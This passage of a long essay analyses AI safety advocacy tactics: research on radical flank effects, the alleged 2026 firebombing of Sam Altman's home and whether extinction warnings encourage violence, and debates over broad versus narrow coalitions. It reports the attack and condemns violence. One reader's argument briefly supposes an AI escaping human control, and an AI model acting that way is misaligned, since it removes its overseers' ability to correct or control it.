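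The organisers could have addressed both audiences at different times. A letter to employees can be friendly and full of shared references, but a street sign has to make sense to passers-by.

### What research on other movements has found

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how the public reacts to AI protests. The closest evidence comes from studies of other movements, whose results appear to conflict because the researchers differed in whose support they measured.

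*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports experiments in which people learned about protests for causes such as animal rights and opposition to abortion. The protesters either behaved moderately or took more extreme action, such as blocking a highway or damaging property. People who saw the extreme version supported the movement less. In most of the experiments they also became less favourable to the cause itself, largely regardless of their politics. The researchers concluded that support fell because observers identified less with the protesters. They thought the behaviour was immoral, felt less connection to the protesters and no longer saw them as people like themselves. The dilemma is that extreme actions are also good at attracting attention.

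In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested how one group's tactics affect support for a moderate group in the same movement. They described the moderate group to everyone in the same way and varied what people read about the other group. When the other group used radical tactics, the moderate group looked more reasonable by contrast and people supported it more, which is called a positive radical flank effect.

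The effect came from radical tactics, not a radical agenda. Advocates often hope that calling for a total ban will shift the Overton window and make ordinary regulation seem moderate. The experiments don't support that hope, but they don't refute it either, because they measured support for groups rather than for laws.

Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a group known for disruptive climate protests, spent several days blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed the same British people before and after the blockade. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a much milder environmental group, and to support it more.

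A study of a real blockade is more realistic than one in which people read about a protest on a screen, but it is weaker evidence that the protest changed their views. The researchers could not randomly choose who heard about the blockade, and people who started paying attention to climate news that week may have warmed to Friends of the Earth for some other reason. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones doesn't rule this out, because it removes only the differences between people that stay fixed over time.

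All three results can be true at once. A group that blocks a road can become less popular while making a more moderate group more popular. But Feinberg and his colleagues found that extreme protest often reduced support for the cause as well, so a moderate group could gain supporters while the law it wants loses them. An AI safety advocate should probably care more about support for the law than about the group's popularity.

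None of these studies covers hunger strikes well. The researchers counted a protest as extreme if it harmed other people or seriously disrupted their lives, whereas a fast harms only the person fasting. A hunger strike may therefore avoid the moral disapproval that a blockade attracts, but also do less to make other groups look moderate. People could also find it strange.

### What a helpful radical flank would need

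A blockade can make moderate AI safety groups look better only if people know that they are separate from the group behind it. Climate groups were easy to tell apart because Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for half a century before Just Stop Oil existed. Few people have heard of any AI safety group, and some of the names are so similar that someone who half-remembers a news report could easily confuse PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race.

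The groups also share people and events. In March 2026, PauseAI members marched alongside Reichstadter, whose methods their own organisation forbids. In November, a lawful rally and an illegal blockade took place at Anthropic's doors on the same day. KQED, the local broadcaster, headlined its report *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Nearly everyone there had obeyed the law, but a reader who saw only the headline would learn only about the four arrests.

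Whether a blockade helps a moderate group could depend on how many people confuse that group with the blockaders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a blockade raises support for the moderates by 3 percentage points among people who can tell the two apart and lowers it by 6 points among people who can't. The moderates then gain overall only if more than two-thirds of the public can tell the difference. If the loss from confusion were only 1 point, they would break even if a quarter could.

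Moderate groups can distinguish themselves more clearly from radical ones by holding separate events and saying publicly what they will not do. For example, after Stop AI expelled Kirchner for hitting its leader, he disappeared and a member warned police that he might be dangerous. PauseAI condemned his actions and stressed that it "has no affiliation with him or his organization". Such statements may anger allies, but moderates gain little from a radical flank unless they distinguish themselves from it.

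The public also has to notice the radical group and connect it with the right issue. Stop AI's press conference drew one outlet, too little attention to change how anyone saw other groups. The occupation of OpenAI's Washington building was more visible, but the students were talking about jobs, water and money in politics. If it made a milder group look attractive by comparison, that group was more likely to be one working on those problems than the Center for AI Safety. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how climate activists disagree about much but share the goal of slowing and reversing the rise in temperature, while the many groups unhappy about AI have no such common goal.

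Finally, the moderates need a request that a newly sympathetic person can support. British drivers who disliked Just Stop Oil could join Friends of the Earth or give it money. Someone who reads about a hunger striker and finds him excessive, but wonders whether he has a point, needs to come across a group with a milder demand before forgetting about him. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing randomly chosen people a news report about the OpenAI blockade, a PauseAI march, Callender's fast or something unrelated, then asking them a few weeks later what they think of each group and of a specific AI safety law. Half of each audience could also see a short statement from PauseAI explaining that it does not break the law, which would show whether advocates can prevent the confusion.

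## Does talk of extinction encourage violence?

Supporters of hunger strikes say that people who fear extinction should act as though they mean it, and nearly all of them rule out violence. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old Texan after an attack on Sam Altman's home. Investigators say he had applied the same idea to murder. In a document he was carrying, he allegedly wrote that he "must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". Some people in the AI industry blamed the way critics of AI talk about the danger. Advocates then had to explain how they could warn of extinction without encouraging violence.

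### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The federal case began with *Criminal Complaint*, in which FBI agent Villalobos (2026) swore in an affidavit that Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco property at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5:00 a.m., Moreno-Gama reached OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

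Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) added that the government would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. California prosecutors charged him with arson and explosives offences and two counts of attempted murder, alleging that he tried to kill Altman and a security guard, according to the SF District Attorney's *TEXAS MAN CHARGED WITH TWO COUNTS OF ATTEMPTED MURDER* (2026).

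According to Villalobos, the document has three parts. In the first, headed "Your Last Warning", the writer says he has killed or tried to kill Altman, and lists the names and addresses of people who appear to be AI executives and investors. The second is about "our impending extinction", and the third is a letter to Altman in case he survived. Investigators believe Moreno-Gama wrote all of it and emailed a similar version to people at his former college the same day.

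Fortune (2026) reported that on 3 December 2025 he wrote in PauseAI's forum on the chat platform Discord, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." His alias there was "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and he called AI development "a race to the grave", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*. KRDO reported that he brought up "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

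Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May. His lawyers say he was ill. At a bail hearing later that month, they said he had no criminal record, had worked at a pizzeria and attended community college, and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February after his mental health declined. The prosecutor replied that Moreno-Gama had planned the attack for weeks. The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in jail to protect the public, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home will remain*.

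In July his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now being treated. The court heard that his diagnosis made him eligible for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not seeking it. A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reported. At such a hearing a judge decides only whether there is enough evidence for a trial. Police had also been looking for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). The call is weak evidence that she was involved, and police had not identified her.

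Gunfire struck Altman's home a few days after the firebombing (Barr, 2026, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's*). Moreno-Gama was already in custody. Commentators sometimes mention the two incidents together, but the shooting counts as violence over AI only if someone shows that AI was the motive.

### Who blamed whom

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told The San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Altman was more conciliatory, writing hours after the attack that fear about AI was justified, but asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with*, 2026).

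Advocacy groups immediately condemned the attack. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" on the day it happened. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed, reporters were asking her about the firebombing.

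PauseAI's international organisation had the most to explain, because the suspect had posted in its forum. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that he sent 34 messages in about two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. Moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group, joined no campaigns and attended no events. PauseAI called it opportunistic to use one man's actions against a whole movement.

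Others pointed out that AI executives had spread the same fears. Gizmodo described their talk of catastrophe as partly a sales tactic and complained that they were now telling everyone else to calm down. If the word "extinction" drives people to violence, Altman helped to popularise it by signing the 2023 extinction statement. Lehane could reply that executives present the danger as something their companies are managing, whereas activists present the companies as the cause. He would then be making a narrower accusation, more about blame and hopelessness than about the warning itself.

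The timing of the attack doesn't show whose words, if any, encouraged it. The New Yorker published a long investigation into Altman a few days earlier, and someone could blame that article just as easily. But if the prosecutor is right that the planning took weeks, it began before the article came out.

### The airstrike passage

People who think the AI safety community has a problem with violence usually cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*. He proposed a worldwide ban on large training runs, with a limit on computing power that would apply to governments and armies too. Signatories would track sales of advanced chips. If a country outside the agreement was building a prohibited cluster, he wrote, they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

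Many readers took this as a call for violence, and some said Yudkowsky had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He replied about ten days later that he had not. He meant that states should destroy the data centre even if its owner was a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. He also argued that every law ultimately rests on force, since people who defy it can go to jail, and that a writer who proposes a law or treaty should admit this openly, so that critics can argue that the treaty doesn't justify the force. He distinguished lawful from unlawful force, giving the example that he thinks many local building restrictions are wrong but does not endorse shooting the councillors who enforce them.

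His distinction between state enforcement and private violence is sound. Governments routinely threaten force to uphold agreements on nuclear weapons, and people don't generally think that a diplomat who defends this is inviting private citizens to bomb a reactor. Leaving out the enforcement would also have understated what his treaty would require.

But readers can easily miss the distinction, because a headline can mention airstrikes without explaining the treaty that would authorise them. Someone who believes both that a data centre threatens every life on Earth and that governments will never act might wonder why only governments may destroy it. Yudkowsky's view gives a practical answer. Companies and countries all over the world can build AI, so one person who attacks one company can't stop it, but a treaty might. Villalobos does not mention the *TIME* article or airstrikes when describing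 Moreno-Gama's document, so there is no public evidence that the passage influenced Moreno-Gama.

### How a warning might lead to violence

A person who reasoned from a warning about extinction to an attack would have to believe that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, that a few identifiable people are causing this, that no lawful action can stop them, and that violence can. Advocates who sound certain of doom reinforce the first belief, and those who call developers enemies reinforce the second. The third comes from despair. Advocates who say that violence would work are hard to find.

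The fourth belief is the weakest. A company that lost its chief executive would appoint another, tighten its security and keep its engineers. Its rivals would carry on. Officials would become warier of everyone who shared the attacker's cause, including the people asking for a treaty. Even someone who accepts the most alarming forecasts therefore has no good practical argument for violence, apart from the moral rule against killing. But a movement that reaches millions will reach some people in a mental health crisis, who may not examine each step of the reasoning.

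Despair may deserve more attention than fear. A terrified person has a reason to write to a legislator if they think a law could help, but not if they think politics is useless. William MacAskill's criticism that a seemingly impossible demand breeds defeatism reflects the same worry, though he was thinking of people who would give up rather than turn to violence.

The AI industry also contributes to that despair. A second report in Fortune (2026) linked some of the hostility towards AI to the industry's repeated predictions that AI will transform or eliminate people's work. It cited an NBC News poll in which 26% of US voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. When executives present job losses as inevitable, they too tell people that they have no say in what happens. These predictions help explain public anger more than they explain this attack, since the document attributed to Moreno-Gama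 is about extinction.

Climate activism offers some reassurance that alarming language can reach a huge audience without causing much deadly violence. Campaigners have warned of mass death for decades, and one of the best-known groups is called Extinction Rebellion. Activists have blocked roads and damaged property, and the Earth Liberation Front burned down buildings in the 1990s and 2000s, but attempts to kill oil executives have been extremely rare.

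The comparison with climate change has limits, because almost everyone who drives or heats a home shares the blame for climate change, and its damage builds up over decades. AI safety advocates describe a disaster that might come within a few years and that a handful of famous people are causing. Opposition to abortion may be a closer parallel, because many opponents believe that identifiable doctors are killing children. Millions of Americans hold that belief and have never hurt anyone, yet attacks on abortion providers have killed at least 11 people in the United States since 1993. Both facts matter for AI, because they show that such a belief leads hardly anyone to kill, but that a few killings are enough to terrorise a profession.

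Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, psychologists who study radicalisation, similarly distinguish radical opinion from radical action, because most people with extreme opinions never act on them and some people who act were not led to it by ideology. Someone interviewed by KRDO after the attack said it was "not unusual" for movements like this one to "produce a radical flank". If so, a violent fringe could appear however carefully a movement's leaders chose their words.

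### What a handful of cases can show

OpenAI had already responded to a reported threat before the attack on Altman's home. In November 2025, soon after Stop AI expelled Sam Kirchner, the company told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors. Even if researchers count threats as well as attacks, they have too few cases to calculate how often talk of extinction leads to violence.

If attacks on AI executives happen independently and at a steady rate, and one occurs in a year, the underlying rates compatible with that attack at the usual 95% confidence level range from about one every 40 years to between five and six a year. The evidence would fit equally well with a rate that had doubled since 2023 or one that had halved.

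Experiments can't easily show whether talk of extinction encourages violence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a warning reaches 20 million people and drives one in every 10 million of them to violence. It would cause two attacks, but a trial as large as Social Change Lab's, with 3,467 participants, would have only about a one in 2,900 chance of including anyone who would react that way. Lehane could therefore be right that words have consequences even though no ordinary study of messages would detect them, but a single arrest can't show that he is right.

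Researchers would also need to know what would have happened without the warnings. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, as his lawyer says, talk of AI may have influenced whom he attacked more than whether he attacked anyone, since delusions often draw on whatever a society is worried about. In that case, quieter advocacy might have changed the target without preventing the violence. Advocates would still have a reason to avoid directing angry people at named individuals.

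PauseAI argues the opposite, that organised politics prevents violence. It says that without peaceful movements there would still be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. The claim is plausible, though PauseAI has an obvious interest in it. Moreno-Gama's case fits it only partly. He spent two years in the group's forum, so a lawful outlet was available to him, but he never went to an event or joined a campaign. Taking part might have helped him. Nobody can count the people whom a movement talked out of violence, because they leave no police record.

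### What speakers are responsible for

Under the US Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A prediction that AI will kill everyone falls far short of that standard.

Moral responsibility is harder to judge, because a warning can be true and still harm someone. If AI might kill everyone, keeping quiet to avoid provoking one unstable listener would leave everyone else uninformed. The attacker is also responsible for his own choice, to the extent that he was well enough to make one. But speakers can foresee that a large audience will include a few desperate people, so they have less excuse for remarks that add to the risk without making the warning clearer.

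The Center for AI Safety applied a strict version of this standard in 2025, nearly a year before the attack, when it parted with John Sherman, host of the podcast *For Humanity*, over his talk of burning down AI labs. A podcast host can present such a remark as a figure of speech, or as a guess about how angry people would be if they understood the danger, but a research organisation that briefs officials can't rely on strangers to hear it that way. The remark added nothing to the case that AI is dangerous, so the centre could reject it without softening its warning about extinction. In parting with Sherman, though, the centre lost someone it had just chosen for his ability to reach ordinary people.

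Since April 2026, advocates have mostly reaffirmed rules they already had. PauseAI promises to "continue" moderating its forum and condemning violence. In its public statements, it now ties fear closely to lawful action by telling frightened people that they can protest, sign petitions and lobby, in line with the research on health warnings.

Moderators have a harder problem than speakers, because they must decide what to do about a particular person. PauseAI warned Moreno-Gama over the ambiguous message but let him stay, and banned him only after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his posts, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need the posts. An earlier ban would have spared PauseAI some embarrassment but, by the group's own argument, would also have cut him off from people who might have urged restraint.

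## Should advocates join forces with people who have other complaints about AI?

A narrow campaign against extinction risk asks people to support a particular measure, such as a ban on superintelligence, because AI might kill everyone. A broad campaign also recruits people who are angry about lost jobs, chatbots that harm children, surveillance or a data centre near their homes, and adopts some of their demands.

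People with other complaints about AI greatly outnumber those who protest about extinction risk. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. By March 2026, more than 100 American communities had imposed moratoriums on data centres, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

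### The case for breadth

Transformer's essay *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" is slang for ordinary people outside a subculture) argued that AI safety advocates had worked out of sight for so long that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals had filled the gap. Alex McCoy of Humans First said Congress would deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever constituencies organised would shape the law. He thinks AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that have power of their own.

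The essay describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, a data centre is going up behind the local school, and a daughter is thinking of leaving college to work in construction. They could all want AI companies restrained without ever having heard of superintelligence. McCoy calls such grievances "symptoms" of a deeper problem, the enormous power that a few unaccountable investors and executives are gathering. Someone who already resents executives for threatening his job without asking him may be easily persuaded to resent them for risking his life too.

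That is plausible, but the essay doesn't give an example of anyone who came to fear extinction this way. John Sherman urges advocates to take "side roads" through other issues, but he didn't come to fear extinction through one himself. He knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's *TIME* article. The public ranks extinction low among its worries about AI, which is a good reason to open with something else, but this doesn't show that people who join a campaign over jobs will later care about extinction.

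Some people who want a broader movement also object to the narrow makeup of the AI safety community. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that the money created a supply of recruits for AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. Transformer's reporter described the crowd at the March 2026 Stop the AI Race protest as mostly men and nearly all white. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded the group behind the Frame Fellowship, asked how people who don't know how he feels could design a solution that benefits him. He also complained that people in the field rarely try anything without firm proof that it will work, though nobody can prove that a more varied movement would succeed before building one.

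Some of the essay's readers had tried to join the AI safety community. One told Transformer that newcomers who don't accept "the doom thinking" are made to feel crazy or ostracised. Another said that outsiders take courses, volunteer and finally get hired, and then find the culture hostile to them. These comments are anonymous and come from people with a grievance, but a broad coalition would have to keep people like them.

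Other readers objected to the argument itself. McCoy repeated a maxim of left-wing organisers, "center the most impacted", and one reader replied that extinction affects everyone equally. But McCoy's reason was practical. He thinks the people AI is already hurting will fight hardest. The same reader had a stronger objection to the essay's claim that losing control of AI is a natural extension of losing jobs to it. A company could replace all its workers with AI that obeys it perfectly, and an AI could escape control before it had replaced many workers, so a law that solves one problem may do nothing about the other.

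Another reader feared that the essay's strategy would make AI safety a left-wing cause while Republicans held the White House. He wanted advocates to approach the populist right too, in its own language. He thought mass unemployment and permanent dependence on government payments would horrify those voters as much as anyone else.

### Leicht's case for staying narrow

Anton Leicht published the main argument against a popular movement, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. He starts from the premise that complicated arguments about losing control of AI will not draw large crowds to protests. Organisers would have to make very simple claims and draw on people's feelings about jobs, the environment, inequality and big technology companies.

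He thinks such a movement would soon demand the wrong things. Popular movements hold together around fixed demands, and their members often see a change as betrayal. Useful AI policy, however, changes with the technology. A movement built around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, or around a legal threshold of 10^25 operations for training a model, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everybody could count the deaths, but leaders of an AI movement would struggle to show members why they should change course, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall.

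Members would then drift towards causes that are easier to understand, and politicians could satisfy a general wish for "AI regulation" with laws that do little about catastrophe. Leicht also expects that when a coalition has to give something up in bargaining, it will drop the safety advocates' demand, because environmental and labour groups have bigger lobbies and more voters. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* quotes him on this and calls safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI.

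Leicht also argues that a badly run movement could damage the field's public support and its experts' credibility. Politicians see 5,000 activists as a sign of much wider public concern, but will discount them if they learn that donors recruited and organised them. Experts would lose credibility because opponents would blame research institutes for protesters' worst behaviour. A radical flank helps only if it keeps its distance from moderate groups, and Leicht doubts that groups with the same funders could do that.

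Opponents have since accused the movement of being astroturf, a fake grassroots campaign. Curtis made the charge on a conservative website in July 2026, in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. This fits Leicht's prediction, but opponents would probably say the same about any inconvenient movement, and there is no sign that the article changed a legislator's vote.

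Leicht does support some alliances. He would like to see many small organisations that each speak for one constituency, such as workers or artists. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. He argues that larger movements could not easily capture such groups, and that the groups' mistakes would not damage the reputations of safety organisations.

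Leicht also favours a bargain with the industry. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he suggests letting federal law override many state AI laws in return for narrow safety rules on the most advanced models. He wants a deal soon because he expects both the industry and the safety groups to become marginal within their own coalitions as more of the public takes an interest. Such a deal would probably end any broad alliance, since states have passed many of the laws that protect children and workers from AI.

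### Could safety advocates steer a broad movement?

Sherman replied furiously to Leicht's essay, asking how a small group in San Francisco could presume to decide who may discuss a threat to his children. He wrote that no mass movement had ever succeeded without the masses, and that people believe their neighbours far more readily than they believe experts. Leicht answered that he objected only to organisations building up public involvement as a strategy, not to people joining in. He argued that if the public is as ready as Sherman says, nobody needs to build a movement.

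Funding alone does not show that the complaints of a campaign's supporters are insincere. Trade unions and environmental groups also recruit members and pay organisers, and few people conclude that their members' grievances are fake. Secret funding would be a better reason for suspicion.

Another reader questioned Leicht's claim that movements cannot change their demands. Leicht had cited the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union as a movement tied to one policy. The reader pointed out that much the same coalition had since regrouped around migration under the same leader, blaming elites for thwarting Brexit. A movement to pause AI might likewise keep expanding its goals. The reader didn't find this comforting, because movements that behave this way seldom produce good policy.

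A later critic thought Leicht was worrying about an unlikely case, in which safety advocates have enough influence to popularise a pause but not enough to shape it. The critic said an anti-AI movement was forming regardless, so advocates should get involved and steer it. Leicht agreed that the movement would form anyway, but doubted that advocates could steer it as precisely as they would need to. A voter who fears for her job may be content if AI development stops in the United States alone, but someone who fears extinction needs other countries to stop too. That requires international enforcement, which is costly and difficult, and which most of the coalition does not need.

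Partners may also disagree about what is wrong with AI. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) distinguishes AI populists, who think the problem is who controls the technology, from AI safety groups, who think advanced AI could itself be catastrophic. Public ownership of the AI companies might satisfy many populists, but if Yudkowsky is right, a publicly owned superintelligence would kill just as many people.

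Leicht and his critics mostly disagree about how often a strong safety rule would survive the bargaining if advocates ran a broad campaign. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a narrow campaign has a 3% chance of passing a law with the strong rule. A broad campaign has a 20% chance of passing some law, but the rule survives the bargaining only one time in ten. The broad campaign then has a 2% chance of getting the rule, so the narrow one is better. If the rule survived one time in four, the broad campaign's chance would be 5%, and it would be the better choice.

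Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any reason for concern about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. Keeping the demand fixed makes it harder for other causes to capture the group. It also limits who will join, because somebody who only wants a lower electricity bill has little reason to demand a halt to advanced AI.

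The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed in June 2026, has spent time with both AI researchers and populists. She sees a real danger of misdirected energy but thinks broad politics can coexist with precise policymaking. She thinks people protest against data centres because they feel they have no other way to exert influence. This suggests that a broad movement could create pressure while specialists write the law. Narrow persuasion can also produce results by itself. A three-person ControlAI team talked to parliamentarians about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred, from several parties, to back AI safety measures publicly.

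### Is it honest to campaign on electricity bills?

Someone who mainly fears extinction can campaign honestly for lower electricity bills if they believe what they say about the bills, want the problem fixed and don't hide their main reason for campaigning. Sherman meets the last condition because he is open about his main concern. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a left-leaning essay that looks for ways to interest right-wingers in AI safety, favors a movement that engages everyone, but it also expresses "zero interest in pretending" to hold other people's politics.

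Alliances are harder when the advocate doubts the other group's claims. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people who badly misunderstand the situation. He gave data centres' water use as an example of something the two sides cannot agree on. An advocate who thinks the water complaint is mistaken can still march beside people who make it, but shouldn't print it on a leaflet. Some organisers think that publicly correcting allies about water use does more harm than good because it sounds condescending. That may be a good reason to choose a tactful moment, but it has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

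Hidden motives also matter because allies with different motives will settle for different things. If a developer offered to pay the whole neighbourhood's electricity bills, a homeowner who joined the campaign to save money would accept, while an organiser who fears superintelligence would want to keep fighting. The homeowner can fairly expect to know this beforehand. Leicht's small organisations raise the same problem. If a safety donor funds an artists' group partly to win allies for other bills, the artists and the legislators they meet should know who is paying. Leicht does require that such groups credibly represent their members' convictions, which would rule out a front group.

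Openness may also be good tactics. A reader of *AI populism's safety problem* thought that Sanders, the leading left-wing populist in the United States, could win people over because nobody suspects him of talking about extinction to promote technology companies. The reader also thought Sanders seemed sincere because he takes up environmental concerns that many safety advocates consider unimportant. Populists have their own doubts about what safety advocates want. The same reader said that Anthropic had lost the trust of progressives by helping to defeat Nida Allam, a congressional candidate, and Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, has accused traditional safety groups of "coziness around AI development".

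### Did extinction talk distract from present harms?

In 2023, researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies AI's present harms, objected to much more than the pause letter, which makes them less natural allies than they might seem. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the hypothetical danger a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the real problem. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that treating hypothetical harms as more important than existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention from the existing ones.

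Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested part of this claim in a 2025 paper, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various dangers. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, as *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also reports. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

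This is good evidence that the public can take in a warning about extinction without forgetting discrimination or fraud. The experiments were large and randomised, but reading a few headlines is unlike living through months of news coverage. The critics also worried about how legislators and donors divide their limited time and money, which a survey of the public can't measure.

The evidence from 2023 is mixed, but it mostly suggests that talk of extinction did not draw attention and money away from other complaints about AI. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of advanced models. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021, and ten philanthropies later promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.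 However, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November concerned subjects related to extinction, so ministers may have had less time there for other problems. None of this shows what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction.

AlgorithmWatch, a digital-rights group, still objects to how the field allocates its resources, pointing out that OpenAI has offered grants specifically for research on aligning superhuman AI. Those grants took money away from work on present harms only if OpenAI would otherwise have spent it there, which is far from obvious. Ethics researchers may also object simply because they don't believe the extinction forecasts, and proof that the forecasts distracted nobody from present harms would not change their minds.

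### Alliances between left and right

The broadest alliance so far came together in 2025 to defeat a proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, which Republicans had put into President Trump's main budget bill. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how opponents from both parties got it removed, for very different reasons. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped to pass a law protecting children and didn't want Congress to undo it. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors wanted to keep their states' powers. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was one of the first lawmakers to attack the proposal, and he joined Rand Paul and Ron Johnson in rebelling against their party. Left-wing senators and union leaders opposed it too.

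Senator Ted Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to cut the ban to five years and add exemptions. It collapsed after Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and others complained to Blackburn's office. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

The partners didn't have to agree about the risk of extinction. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, objects to advanced AI on religious grounds and calls it blasphemous to try to create something greater than the human mind. Roger McNamee, an investor who criticises the industry, told Woolf that this kind of software could not threaten humanity's existence unless it put everybody out of work and caused a revolution.

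Supporters of a broad movement can cite the vote as proof that their approach works. Leicht counts it as evidence for his side, because senators believed the opposition was genuine and PauseAI contributed very little compared with Bannon. The alliance also had an unusually easy task, because partners can block a proposal they all dislike without agreeing on what a law should say, which they would have to do to pass one.

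The Future of Life Institute has tried to turn this shared dislike into a programme. In March 2026, Hardin announced a statement of principles on the institute's behalf in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. Signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include the technology arm of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, alongside PauseAI and ControlAI. One of the institute's co-founders also helped to start the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Safety advocates are helping to build this movement under their own names, so opponents can't easily accuse them of hiding their involvement.

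Sanders and Bannon both spoke at an event the institute organised in Washington on 15 September 2026. Each warned of potentially catastrophic risks and attacked the power of AI billionaires. Sanders called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, but Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Sanders also wanted Congress to pass a law, while Bannon preferred an order from Trump because legislation would take too long (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*).

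Their disagreement over China is serious for anyone who fears extinction. A worldwide halt needs China's consent, and a campaign to isolate the country could make that harder to get. Tighter limits on chips might slow Chinese AI companies in the meantime, so Bannon's policy has some use, but it can't replace a treaty.

### How extinction fared in the data centre bill

Sanders's campaign against data centres shows in more detail what happens to concern about extinction risk inside a broad coalition. The environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium in October 2025. Its policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the idea "out of hand". Sanders endorsed it in December, citing AI's effects on jobs and on children's development (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*).

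In February 2026 Denver announced its own moratorium. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders responded with *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a statement that began with land, water and electricity costs. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, policy advocate Nat Purser noted that Sanders turned next to jobs and left AI safety until last, and she inferred that the proposal was really about opposition to local construction. Sanders may instead have been taking Sherman's indirect approach by starting with what Denver's residents already cared about.

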